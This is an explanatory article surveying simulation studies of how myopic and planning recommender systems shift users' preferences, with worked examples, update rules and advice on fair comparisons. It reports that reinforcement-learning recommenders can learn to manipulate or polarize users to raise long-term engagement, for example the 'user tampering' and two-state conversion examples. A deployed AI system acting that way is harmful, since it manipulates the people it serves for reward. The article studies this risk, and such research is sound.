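# Simulation Studies of Preference Drift Under Myopic and Planning Recommenders

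## What the simulations model and what they compare

A recommender system is software that picks a few videos, songs, articles or products from a large catalogue to show each person. People's choices supply the data that train the recommender, and its recommendations influence their next choices. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) call this a feedback loop in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. Much of the research on the loop concerns consumption, for instance whether recommendations concentrate sales on a few hits. Studies of preference drift examine whether the tastes or opinions behind that consumption change with what the recommender shows.

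Researchers study drift by simulating many users whose tastes respond to content, connecting them to a recommender, and measuring how far their tastes move. They often compare two kinds of recommender. A myopic recommender picks whatever should get the best immediate response and ignores later responses. A planning recommender picks content to maximize the total response over many future moments, so changing a user's tastes can increase that total by improving later responses.

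### One turn of the loop

The user starts with a preference. The recommender shows a short list of items, called a slate, and the user chooses one. The recommender records the choice, and the user's preference changes a little before the next slate.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preference at step t as uₜ, a list of numbers with one entry for each feature of the content. Each item x is a list of the same length. The item's value to the user is the product uₜ·x, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For example, if the features are comedy and politics and the user's preference is (0.8, 0.6), a pure comedy clip (1, 0) is worth 0.8 to the user and a pure political clip (0, 1) is worth 0.6.

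People do not always take the item they value most, so a simulation needs a choice model, the rule that turns preferences and a slate into a choice. A common one is the logit model:

P(user chooses x) = exp(β uₜ·x) / Σ exp(β uₜ·y), with the sum running over every item y in the slate.

The number β sets how closely choices follow preferences. With both clips in the slate, the user above picks the comedy clip about 55 percent of the time if β is 1 and about 69 percent if β is 4. At β = 0, the user is equally likely to pick any item.

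The recommender maximizes engagement, which Carroll and colleagues measure as the product uₜ·x and other studies measure as clicks, likes or ratings. Its record contains only slates and responses, so it has to infer what it can about uₜ from the user's choices.

The last step is the update rule, which turns the present preference and the item shown or chosen into the next preference. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give about the simplest one possible. A user's opinion on a single topic is a number x between 0 and 1, the recommended content has a stance r on the same scale, and

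new x = (1 − α)x + αr,

where α, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly content pulls. Their recommender shows r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, a user who begins at 0.6 moves to 0.64, then to 0.676, and after ten steps stands at about 0.86. One who begins at 0.4 falls to about 0.14 in the same time. A gap of 0.2 between the two has become a gap of 0.72, and nothing in the recommender's rule refers to the future.

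Whether a recommender is myopically optimal depends on the reward it is supposed to maximize. De Pasquale and colleagues later take engagement to be proportional to x·r. Under that formula, r = 1 produces more engagement than r = 0 from every user with any interest, including the one at 0.4. Their recommender is myopically optimal only if engagement instead measures how close the content is to the user's opinion.

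Published simulations model this cycle differently. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, the user picks from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks from items they already know about or come across. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Jannach and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework in which a user may consume an item without reporting a rating. Carroll and colleagues require the user to choose an item from every slate, which they concede is unrealistic.

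Simulations also differ in how they model the recommender. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) update the recommender's representation of the user after every interaction but not its trained parameters, because commercial systems very rarely retrain after each click. Their simulated users follow fixed rules of behaviour, yet the popularity of the items they receive still shifts over a run. A change in recommendations therefore does not show that users' preferences have changed. To model preference drift, a simulation needs a rule that updates the preferences themselves.

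### Preference and drift

In this literature, a "preference" is the variable in the user model that determines how much the user values each item or how often they click it, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses preferences, opinions, beliefs and interests interchangeably, which is harmless in a simulation where one number stands for all of them. Carroll and colleagues more cautiously call their variable a hidden cause of momentary behaviour and say that it is not well suited to capturing what a person wants over the long term.

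Preference drift is the change in that variable over a run, measured against a stated baseline. The baseline matters because almost any content will shift the opinion of a user who can be influenced. If De Pasquale and colleagues' user at 0.6 received content with stances drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the opinion would move toward 0.5 on average, reaching about 0.53 after ten steps. The aligned recommender's drift is 0.26 relative to the user's starting point but about 0.33 relative to the random recommender.

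### What each recommender maximizes

Write rₜ for the engagement at step t. A myopic recommender chooses the slate that maximizes the expected value of

rₜ.

A planning recommender chooses slates, now and later, to maximize the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much each later step counts. At γ = 0 only the first step counts, so the planning recommender becomes myopic. Carroll and colleagues train both recommenders with the same method, setting γ to 0 for the myopic one and 0.99 for the planning one. At 0.99, engagement ten steps away still counts for about 90 percent of its value.

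Researchers usually train the planning recommender by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts toward those that bring more reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the standard framing, the Markov decision process. It consists of states (summaries of how the user responded to recent recommendations), actions (the items to recommend), a reward for engagement, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action, and the discount factor. The state need not include the user's opinions. Those opinions affect how the user responds to recommendations, and training can exploit that pattern without representing the opinions themselves.

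The myopic and planning objectives can lead to different recommendations, as an invented example shows. A user gives cooking videos 0.6 units of engagement every time. The same user gives conspiracy videos 0.5 at first, but one viewing raises that to 0.9. Over two steps, with discount factor γ, showing cooking videos yields 0.6 + 0.6γ and showing conspiracy videos yields 0.5 + 0.9γ. The myopic recommender shows cooking videos because they get more engagement at the first step. A planning recommender with γ above one third shows conspiracy videos because the gain at the second step outweighs the small loss at the first.

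Researchers disagree somewhat about how far platforms already plan in this sense. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to integrate reinforcement learning into their recommenders, and Carroll and colleagues point to work led by YouTube and Meta. In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues described the methods as promising but still largely experimental and not widely deployed.

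### A reason to move preferences, and moving them

If conspiracy videos in the invented case start at 0.7 and nothing else changes, the myopic recommender shows them too, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. Watching them raises the user's interest to 0.9, as before. The recommender has changed the user's preference without an incentive to do so, since the later gain had no weight in its choice.

Discussions of recommenders often confuse whether an incentive exists with whether the system acts on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms that separate the two. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a program's inputs caused by the program's own behaviour, such as a change in its users. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given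 enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner does perform the behaviour. Changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict can improve a recommender's results, so the incentive is present. Myopia is one way to hide it, since the benefit arrives only at later steps.

Preferences can still drift when a recommender's incentive to change them is hidden. In a footnote, Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They generally favour the former, because a recommender with an incentive to preserve preferences would also resist changes that come from good arguments or evidence. In their toy news simulation, readers become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top, whichever recommender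 is running, so drift occurs by construction. The experiment tested whether a training procedure that selected among recommenders on their longer-run results would make the drift faster or larger, and it did both.

Kasirzadeh and Evans focus on the incentive for "user tampering", which they define as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement. They trace a causal path in which a recommendation can change the user's interests, the changed interests affect how the user responds to the next recommendation, and that response is the reward. A planning recommender can gain from changing the user's interests in this way, while a myopic one cannot. The myopic recommender's choices still affect those interests, however, and in Carroll and colleagues' simulation it pushed users in the same direction as the planning recommender, though less strongly.

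The evidence that planning causes drift is the difference in drift between the planning and myopic runs, since the same users might have moved as far under a myopic recommender. A small difference is ambiguous. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it has too little capacity or training, or by chance, so a planning recommender may have had something to gain from causing extra drift even if it caused none.

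### Why researchers simulate

The most obvious reason to use simulations is that logs of real people's behavior don't record their preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but only Alice is likely to click on an article about federal politics next. Yao and colleagues describe the same problem with a food recommender whose users eat a lot of dessert. It is hard to tell from observational data how much the recommender encouraged this and how much the users wanted dessert anyway. In a simulation, the researcher defines the users' preferences and can read them at every step.

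Experiments on real people would address part of this, but drift may take months. Adomavicius and colleagues warn that long field experiments can be prohibitively expensive and may still not control for confounding factors, while the usual offline test, which predicts withheld items in a fixed dataset, cannot show how users would have responded to different recommendations over time. Academic researchers also often lack access to deployed systems. An experiment testing whether a recommender pushes people toward extreme opinions might also push its participants toward them. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) lists the lack of ethical risk to human participants as an advantage of simulation.

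Simulation also permits a cleaner comparison. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) distinguishes controlled studies, in which different groups receive different recommendations, from observational ones, in which a single principle of recommendation covers everyone. A simulated comparison of myopic and planning recommenders is an unusually strict controlled study, because the same users can go through both conditions from the same starting point. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) argues more generally that real applications differ in too many respects at once, whereas simulated ones can differ only where the researcher chooses. However, the simulated users are invented, so the comparison does not show whether real people change in the same way.

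Simulations of recommenders predate the concern about planning. In 2009, Fleder and Hosanagar examined how recommendations affect the diversity of sales. Studies of feedback loops followed in the late 2010s. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt reported in 2018 that repeated recommendation made simulated users behave more alike and made the recommendations less useful to them, and Jiang and colleagues studied in 2019 how feedback loops narrow what users see. Around the same time, engineers began to build simulators such as RecSim (2019) for training and testing reinforcement-learning recommenders. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had meanwhile argued that such a recommender might learn to change its users' interests and beliefs rather than serve them. Krueger and colleagues simulated a version of this problem in 2020. In 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a reinforcement-learning recommender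 that polarized users early so that later political content would succeed more reliably, and in 2022 Carroll and colleagues compared myopic and planning recommenders. Researchers also continue to study diversity. Using shopping and music data, Barlacchi and colleagues found in 2026 that the diversity of what each simulated user consumes falls over time under every recommender they tried, though this does not show what happens to users' preferences.

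Anyone running or judging a study of preference drift needs to be able to tell how much of the drift in simulated users would have occurred under any recommender, how much comes from optimizing for the next click, and how much planning adds.

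## Choosing how simulated users change in response to content

Researchers who simulate preference drift must choose an update rule, which specifies how content changes users. This choice can fix the direction of the drift before any recommender runs. Under some published rules, a user who sees a disliked video dislikes it more afterwards, while under others the same user starts to like it. Researchers usually write these rules by hand in a line or two of algebra, and the evidence for them ranges from about 200 laboratory studies to little more than plausibility.

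Many simulations represent the user's present preference, p, and the item, q, as vectors rescaled to length one, so their dot product p·q is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the item matches the user's taste exactly, 0 if the user is indifferent, and −1 if the item is the exact opposite of that taste.

### From preference to choice

Some rules change the user's preference only after a click or a choice, so the choice model determines which items can affect it. In the logit model, the odds of choosing item x over item y are exp(β(p·x − p·y)), so they depend on the difference between the two items' values and not on the other items in the slate.

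The mix of items in a slate still strongly affects what a user picks. Carroll and colleagues describe a slate by the proportion of each type of item in it and multiply each type's logit weight by that proportion. The earlier user with preference (0.8, 0.6) and β = 1 picks comedy about 55 percent of the time from an even slate and about 92 percent of the time from a slate that is 90 percent comedy, even though the user's preference is the same in both cases.

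The logit model also cannot separate strong tastes from consistent choices, because doubling every number in p and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same. If an update rule lets p grow longer instead of rescaling it, users' choices become more predictable as their tastes become more extreme.

Carroll and colleagues used β, which sets how consistently simulated users choose, to give the recommender an incentive to shift preferences. β peaks at two points in preference space, with a value of 1 at one and 4 at the other. Consistent users pick high-value items more often, so a recommender gets more engagement from users near those points. The drift in that experiment therefore depends on the choice model as well as the update rule.

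Other simulations let users decline. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, tested a recommender that deliberately steers people toward a target item, and gave their simulated users this click model:

chance of a click = σ(w(p·q − b − 0.8))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The parameter w sets how sharply clicks respond to preference, and b measures the user's boredom with that item. A fresh item has a 50% chance of being clicked when its cosine with the preference is 0.8.

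*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) presents an open-source Python package for simulating recommenders. By default, its simulated users always choose the highest-scoring item they are shown, according to the package's *Source code for components.users*. The logit model gives the same behaviour when β is very large. Because the choice is forced, a user shown only disliked items still picks one, and a rule that reinforces choices then moves the user toward it. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a "choose nothing" option to every slate.

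### Toward the item or away from it

Biased assimilation is the claim that people agree more strongly with content they already agree with and disagree more strongly with content they oppose. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, write it as

new p = p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length one,

where η is the step size. If the user likes the item, p·q is positive and the rule adds some of the item to the preference. If the user dislikes it, the rule subtracts some. An item to which the user is indifferent has no effect. Every reaction strengthens itself, so a user who keeps seeing one item ends up at that item or at its exact opposite. Dean and Morgenstern also consider a step size that shrinks over time, for users who become harder to influence.

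Mere exposure is the claim that people come to like what they see often, whether or not they liked it at first. The version in Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, is

new p = (1 − γ)p + γq,

so the user covers a fixed fraction γ of the distance to whatever the recommender shows. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.) De Pasquale and colleagues' opinion rule has the same form in one dimension.

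The choice of update rule can determine whether showing a video makes a simulated user like it more or less. Suppose a user's preference p and a video q are vectors of length one with a cosine of −0.5, and the recommender shows the video once. Under biased assimilation with η = 0.1, the new preference is p − 0.05q. Its product with q is −0.55 and its length is about 1.026, so the cosine falls to about −0.54. Under mere exposure with γ = 0.1, the new preference is 0.9p + 0.1q. Its product with q is −0.35 and its length is about 0.854, so after rescaling to length one the cosine rises to about −0.41. After ten showings, the cosine is about −0.83 under biased assimilation, a strong dislike, and about +0.51 under mere exposure, a moderate liking.

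Both rules move users toward content they already like. Ten showings raise a starting cosine of +0.5 to about 0.83 under biased assimilation and 0.92 under mere exposure. A myopic recommender that estimates tastes well will mostly show liked items, so its users may drift in much the same direction under either rule. A random recommender will show many disliked items, on which the rules disagree. The choice of rule can therefore change drift under the random baseline more than drift under the recommender being studied.

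Mere exposure has much better evidence than biased assimilation. Curmei and colleagues cite Bornstein's 1989 review of about 200 studies. Many such experiments use meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read them, which controls for earlier exposure but provides little evidence about videos or news. Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield used more realistic stimuli in 2013, pictures of invented but plausible products. Each further showing raised the rated attractiveness of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the showing drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. A single fixed γ leaves out this difference between unobtrusive and conspicuous exposure.

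The formula also includes an effect that these experiments do not establish. With γ = 0.1 and no rescaling, showing a user one item cuts their interest in every unrelated item by 10 percent, but people who grow fonder of one product shape do not necessarily lose interest in everything else.

Dean and Morgenstern take biased assimilation from a mathematical model of opinion polarization by Hązła and colleagues (2019). They point to radicalization and online rabbit holes as signs that content changes preferences, but other update rules could also produce these patterns. They also cite work by Wang and Lin (2003) on users who quickly tired of highly similar recommendations, an effect that works against biased assimilation.

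### Preferences that follow clicks

Click-reinforcement rules distinguish seeing an item from consuming it, which Curmei and colleagues' formulas do not. In Bi and colleagues' simulator, a click changes the preference to 0.8p + 0.2q. This is mere exposure with γ = 0.2, except that the preference stays the same without a click. The user at −0.5 would move to about −0.28 after clicking on the disliked video, but would seldom click on it. Users therefore drift toward items near their existing tastes, as under biased assimilation, but disliked items do not push them away. Bi and colleagues support the rule with earlier papers on preference shifts in recommenders, not with an experiment on people.

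T-RECS implements a similar idea by rotating the user's preference vector toward the item. Its drift parameter, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the angle between them that is closed after each interaction. The user at −0.5 is 120 degrees from the item, so a drift of 0.1 reduces the angle to 108 degrees and brings the cosine to about −0.31. Mere exposure with the same setting gave −0.41, so the same parameter value can change preferences by different amounts in the two models. The default drift is 0, which keeps preferences fixed for the whole run.

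A more elaborate rule comes from Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, some of whom worked at Facebook. Their recommender gives each item a score s and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s). The user's actual probability of liking it is

σ(s) + γ·a(s)·r(s), with r(s) = 2.33·s·exp(−s²),

where γ is the user's sensitivity and a(s) keeps the result between 0 and 1. It equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones. The function r is the drift function. It is positive for liked items and negative for disliked ones, peaks at a score of about 0.7, and then fades, on the reasoning that people with firm opinions are hard to move further. With γ = 0.5, a score of 0.7 gives a predicted chance of 67 percent and an actual chance of 83 percent. At a score of 2 the two differ by only half a percentage point.

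In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, users are always a little more extreme than the recommender's estimate of them. As the recommender learns from their responses and raises its estimate, they stay ahead of it. Curmei and colleagues object that the platform's private estimate enters the user's preference directly. In reality, an estimate can affect someone only through what the platform shows. Kalimeris and colleagues also tested, on a live video recommender, whether showing less objectionable content would raise engagement, but they did not test whether people's tastes follow the drift function.

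### Surprise, boredom and return

Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat behaviour that brings rewards and avoid behaviour that brings punishment. Curmei and colleagues adapt it by making the preference respond to surprise:

new p = p + γ|s|(sign(s)·q − p), where s = arctan(rating − average of past ratings)

and s now stands for surprise. The average gives recent ratings more weight. Content that beats expectations attracts the user, and content that falls short drives the user toward the opposite of the item. A person who has been giving ratings of around 0.5 and rates a sports video at −0.5 will move away from sports. If the recent average had been −0.8, the same video would be a pleasant surprise and the person would move toward it.

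The rule's printed formula subtracts the current rating from the average, which gives surprise the opposite sign from the one described in the accompanying text. The arctangent also ranges up to about 1.57, so it needs rescaling to stay within the stated range of −1 to 1.

The evidence for this rule is about behaviour, and Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that applying the rule to preferences is an assumption. In the closest experiment they found, by Fagerstrøm, Arntzen and Foxall (2011), people chose between two simulated online shops while the researchers varied features such as price and delivery time. A significant fraction of the participants followed the incentives, but choosing the cheaper shop does not show that a person's taste in shops has changed.

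Hedonic adaptation is the return of satisfaction to a usual level after something has raised or lowered it. Its formula contains no item at all:

new p = p + γ(p̄ − p),

where p̄ is a fixed baseline preference. The user goes back to p̄ at the same speed under every recommender. A simulation that used only this rule could produce considerable drift, for instance in users who start far from their baselines, but none of it would depend on what the recommender showed.

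In several experiments with ordinary content, people's enjoyment declined with exposure. Nelson and Meyvis found in 2008 that enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. Chugani, Irwin and Redden reported in 2015 a drop of about 12 points over three 15-second viewings of a painting. These experiments lasted minutes at most. Because they measured declining enjoyment of the same song or painting, they support a rule in which users get bored at least as well as one in which content has no effect.

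Bi and colleagues model boredom, also called satiation, in two ways. When at least five of a user's last ten clicks fall in the same category, the simulator multiplies the user's preference for that category by 0.8 and rescales the whole preference to length one. Each interaction with an item also adds 0.1 to that item's boredom term b in the click model. After two interactions, even a user whose taste matches the item perfectly has only a 50% chance of clicking. Item boredom changes the chance of a click but not the preference, so only category boredom counts as preference drift.

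Both forms push against narrowing, but rescaling also strengthens the user's other preferences. If a user with preferences of 0.8 for comedy and 0.6 for politics tires of comedy, the comedy preference drops to 0.64. Rescaling then gives about 0.73 and 0.68, so the user becomes more interested in politics without having seen any political content.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, anchors people to where they began. In its original setting, people combine the opinions of those around them with their own first opinion, which never loses its influence. With a recommender's content r in place of other people's opinions, and with some weight on the user's current opinion, one version is

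new x = ax₀ + (1 − a − c)x + cr,

where x₀ is the first opinion, a is the strength of the anchor and c the pull of the content. Mere exposure and hedonic adaptation produce the same formula together if the baseline is the user's starting preference.

The anchor limits how far preferences can drift. With a = c = 0.1, a user who starts at 0.6 and sees only content at 1 settles at 0.8, whereas without the anchor the user would approach 1. No recommender can push this user past 0.8, however far ahead it plans, so the researcher's choice of a and c limits how much difference planning can make. The experiments on hedonic adaptation support such an anchor only loosely, because enjoying a song less over time is different from returning to one's first opinion of it.

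### Tastes chosen for convenience

The economists Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues proposed in 2021 that people partly choose their own preferences. Someone who expects a feed full of comedy, for example, will enjoy it more if they come to like comedy. The theory accounts for conformity and for "sour grapes", in which people stop wanting what they cannot have.

Carroll and colleagues adapted this theory for the users in their comparison of myopic and planning recommenders. After each slate, the user forms an expectation of future slates that exaggerates whatever was most common. The simulator cubes each item type's share and rescales the results, so a slate with 60 percent comedy and 40 percent politics leads the user to expect about 77 percent comedy. The user then evaluates each possible new preference p′ by

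V(p′) = the expected value of λp·x + (1 − λ)p′·x,

where x is the item the user expects to choose later. The probability of adopting p′ is proportional to exp(β′V(p′)), which is the logit model again, with tastes in place of items and its own consistency parameter β′.

The parameter λ is the weight on value under the present preference. Carroll and colleagues set it to 0.9 and call it "mindset flexibility", although a higher λ makes users less willing to change. The present preference can slow the change only if the expected choice x depends on the candidate p′. If x came from the expected slate regardless of p′, the term λp·x would be the same for every candidate and cancel out of the probabilities.

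This rule makes drift depend on what users expect to see, so a recommender can shift their preferences by filling slates with items they never choose. Curmei and colleagues point out that Carroll and colleagues do not discuss whether people respond to recommendations in this way. Carroll and colleagues caution that their results might not hold for real users' preference dynamics.

### The same recommenders under different rules

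Curmei and colleagues ran the same set of recommenders on users with different update rules. One recommender picked items at random, one repeated a single item, and a greedy one picked the item with the highest predicted rating. Others picked items using the logit formula, with β now setting how strongly they favoured high predicted ratings. None planned ahead. In the main runs, the recommenders estimated preferences from noisy ratings.

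Under mere exposure, the greedy recommender settled on one item and the user's preference converged to it. Random recommendations kept preferences scattered around zero, and the logit recommenders made preferences wander across the range of available items. Under hedonic adaptation alone, the user's preference returned to the baseline whatever the recommender did.

Operant conditioning produced cycles under the greedy recommender. The user's liking for an item grew as long as each rating beat expectations. Once expectations caught up, a small random dip put a rating below them, and interest collapsed toward zero. After the user's expectations had fallen far enough, another item could start a new cycle. The rule for how users change thus determined whether a greedy recommender captured them, sent them through cycles of enthusiasm and boredom, or had no lasting effect on them.

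The patterns changed little when Curmei and colleagues gave the recommenders direct access to preferences, so errors in estimating preferences did not cause the patterns. Mixing the rules produced intermediate behaviour. A little hedonic adaptation kept mere-exposure users closer to their baseline but did not stop them from wandering. When they combined mere exposure with operant conditioning, halving the strength of mere exposure was enough to bring the cycles back.

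Curmei and colleagues use such results to test the rules. They know of no psychological evidence for the cycles, which may mean that their formula for operant conditioning is wrong or that psychologists have not studied this kind of repeated stimulus. They also criticize a 2019 model by Jiang and colleagues as unrealistic because it lets interest in repeated content grow without limit. Their own three rules, alone or in combination, keep preferences within fixed bounds if the step sizes add up to no more than one. This makes the rules more plausible, although a bounded rule can still be wrong.

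Their last experiment shows how the rule for changing users' preferences can mislead a researcher about which recommender is better. They built a "persistent" recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's estimated preference has just moved. It did worse than the logit recommender for users with fixed tastes. For users under mere exposure, it achieved higher average ratings and more varied consumption because it kept shifting their tastes across the catalogue. A researcher who measured only engagement and diversity would have preferred the recommender that manipulated its users more.

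Recorded ratings could help researchers choose between rules. Under mere exposure and a logit recommender, ratings should stay fairly level even as the content changes, whereas operant conditioning predicts swings. Curmei and colleagues did not test either prediction on a deployed system. People may also differ in how they respond, and *Algorithmic Drift* (2024) criticizes most simulation environments for using a simplistic model of behaviour that barely allows for such differences. Some researchers have since trained simulated users on recorded behaviour instead of writing a rule. Researchers who write their own rules can easily check their results by repeating every run under both biased assimilation and mere exposure. If the ranking of the recommenders changes, the result depends on how people respond to content they dislike, and the researchers need evidence about that response before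 drawing any conclusions about a platform.

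## Setting up myopic and planning recommenders for a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires two recommenders that differ only in their planning horizon. Published pairs often differ in other ways. One recommender may be given the users' preferences while the other has to estimate them, or one may have trained on thousands of earlier users while the other learns from scratch for each user. Any of these differences could explain extra drift under the planning recommender.

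### Recommenders that look one step ahead

The simplest myopic recommender is given each user's true preference from the simulation and shows the item with the highest expected engagement. Real platforms can't observe true preferences, but using them in the simulation keeps estimation errors out of the results. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this recommender for users who also influence one another. It shows everyone the same item, and engagement falls with the squared distance between the item's stance and each user's opinion. The best item for the current step is therefore the one whose stance equals the average opinion.

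Most myopic recommenders have to estimate what users like. Some are predictors that the researcher retrains as simulated clicks accumulate. Krueger and colleagues, for example, use a small neural network that learns to predict which article a user will click. Others keep a belief about the user's type. The myopic policy in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) shows the category with the highest expected immediate reward, then updates its belief based on the user's response. It never chooses a category in order to learn more about the user.

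Bandit algorithms try several options, record the responses and increasingly repeat whatever has worked best. A standard bandit gives up some clicks now to learn what will get clicks later, but it assumes that its recommendations do not change the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a simple algorithm related to bandits as a baseline. It runs for 30 steps. For the first ten, it picks at random among left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources, and after that it always picks the source with the highest click rate so far.

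### Recommenders that plan

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted engagement to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. After each recommendation, it moves this estimate toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the engagement just received, s′ is the new state and the maximum runs over the next possible actions a′. With γ = 0, only r remains. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ to 0.999 and keep a table of estimates, in which each state counts the recommendations and clicks for each source so far. Industrial systems would use a neural network instead of a table. Kasirzadeh and Evans preferred the table because this form of Q-learning provably converges to the optimal policy, whereas a network might settle on a harmless policy even if a manipulative one earned more.

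Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probability of each recommendation, raising it for those that led to high total rewards. Carroll and colleagues use proximal policy optimization, a common version that limits how much the policy changes in one update. Their recommender's network has a memory, so it can respond to the whole history of slates and user choices.

Model predictive control, a method from engineering, uses a model of how users change to predict the effects of a sequence of recommendations. It picks the best sequence, shows only the first item, and then plans again. Sprenger and colleagues' planner looks 50 steps ahead. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) uses an infinite horizon and derives the recommendation rule mathematically. Its objective rewards engagement but penalizes polarization and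 large departures from how opinions would evolve without the recommender. Mariano and Frasca show that putting too much weight on engagement can make the whole system unstable. A greedy recommender that maximized engagement alone would not be a fair comparison for this planner, because the planner's penalties also affect drift.

### A two-state example

A small invented example shows how the horizon alone can change the outcome. Every user starts neutral and can become extreme, and the catalogue contains balanced and extreme items. A neutral user clicks balanced items with probability 0.6 and extreme items with probability 0.5. An extreme user clicks extreme items with probability 0.9 and never becomes neutral again. At each step, a balanced item makes a neutral user extreme with probability 0.02, and an extreme item does so with probability 0.2. Both recommenders have access to these probabilities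 and to each user's state.

The myopic recommender shows neutral users balanced items, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. After 50 steps, the share of users still neutral is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, so about 64 percent have become extreme without any planning.

The planning recommender also considers how much more an extreme user is worth. Suppose it shows neutral users balanced items, and let D be the difference in total discounted clicks between an extreme user and a neutral one. The extreme user provides 0.3 more clicks at this step. The neutral user stays neutral with probability 0.98, in which case the same difference applies at the next step, discounted by γ. So

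D = 0.3 + 0.98γD, which gives D = 0.3 / (1 − 0.98γ).

Showing an extreme item instead loses 0.1 clicks now and raises the chance of conversion by 0.18. Doing so is worthwhile if 0.18γD is more than 0.1. Substituting for D gives 0.054γ > 0.1 − 0.098γ, so the planner switches to extreme items when γ exceeds 0.1/0.152, or about 0.66.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner shows everyone extreme items. It converts a neutral user in 5 steps on average, compared with 50 for the myopic recommender, and gets about 7.6 discounted clicks per user instead of 6.5.

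Because the policy switches abruptly, a study's result can depend on which discount factors it compares. A study comparing 0 and 0.5 would find that planning has no effect, while one comparing 0 and 0.7 would find the full tenfold difference in conversion speed. At 0.7, planning increases discounted clicks by only about 2 percent, so a tiny gain in engagement can come with a large increase in drift. The number of steps a model predictive controller looks ahead matters in the same way. Without discounting, a controller that considers two steps, including the present one, shows neutral users balanced items, but one that considers three shows them extreme items. Researchers should therefore test several horizons.

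The comparison also depends on the length of the run. After 10 steps, the planner has made 89 percent of users extreme and the myopic recommender 18 percent, but after 200 steps both figures are above 98 percent. With other click and conversion probabilities, the planner can make fewer users extreme than the myopic recommender does.

### What to hold fixed

The two recommenders should have the same information about users. Suppose the myopic recommender in the example cannot tell neutral users from extreme ones and has only the average click rate for each kind of item across the current population, and that extreme users click balanced items with probability 0.3. Once more than one user in seven is extreme, extreme items get more clicks on average, so the recommender shows them to everyone. This happens after eight steps, and nearly every user is extreme by step 50. A researcher who compared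 this recommender with the fully informed planner after 50 steps would conclude that planning adds almost nothing.

The two recommenders should also explore equally. If the original myopic recommender picks one of the two kinds of item at random 10 percent of the time, neutral users see extreme items at 5 percent of steps. Their chance of conversion rises from 0.02 to 0.029 per step, which adds 13 percentage points to the share of extreme users after 50 steps.

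| Recommender in the two-state example | Extreme after 10 steps | Extreme after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, sees each user's state | 18% | 64% |
| Myopic, sees each user's state, 10% random picks | 25% | 77% |
| Myopic, sees only average click rates | 46% | over 99.9% |
| Planning, discount factor 0.9 | 89% | over 99.9% |

Exploration can also have the opposite effect. De Pasquale and colleagues ran a simulation of 100 users over 30 steps 200 times, with a recommender that occasionally showed content that differed from the user's opinion. Showing more of this content reduced polarization but also reduced engagement. Researchers can keep exploration from affecting the comparison by turning off random picks in both recommenders after training and measuring drift only then.

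A planner needs to know how recommendations change users, but a greedy recommender may have no use for that knowledge. Sprenger and colleagues gave their planner the exact equations for opinion change and gave their greedy recommender only the current opinions. The equations would not have changed the greedy recommender's choices, since immediate engagement depends only on current opinions, so the comparison is a reasonable test of what perfectly informed planning adds. In 1,000 simulations of random 20-user networks, the planner always did better on engagement, but only marginally, and it shifted opinions slightly more. The differences were larger in a six-user network containing one radical who never changed his mind and whom the others ignored. The planner did 57 percent better on long-run engagement there and shifted opinions 24.9 percent more on average, because it moved the other users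 toward the radical so that one item would suit everyone. Sprenger and colleagues doubt that a real platform could learn the dynamics well enough to achieve such gains.

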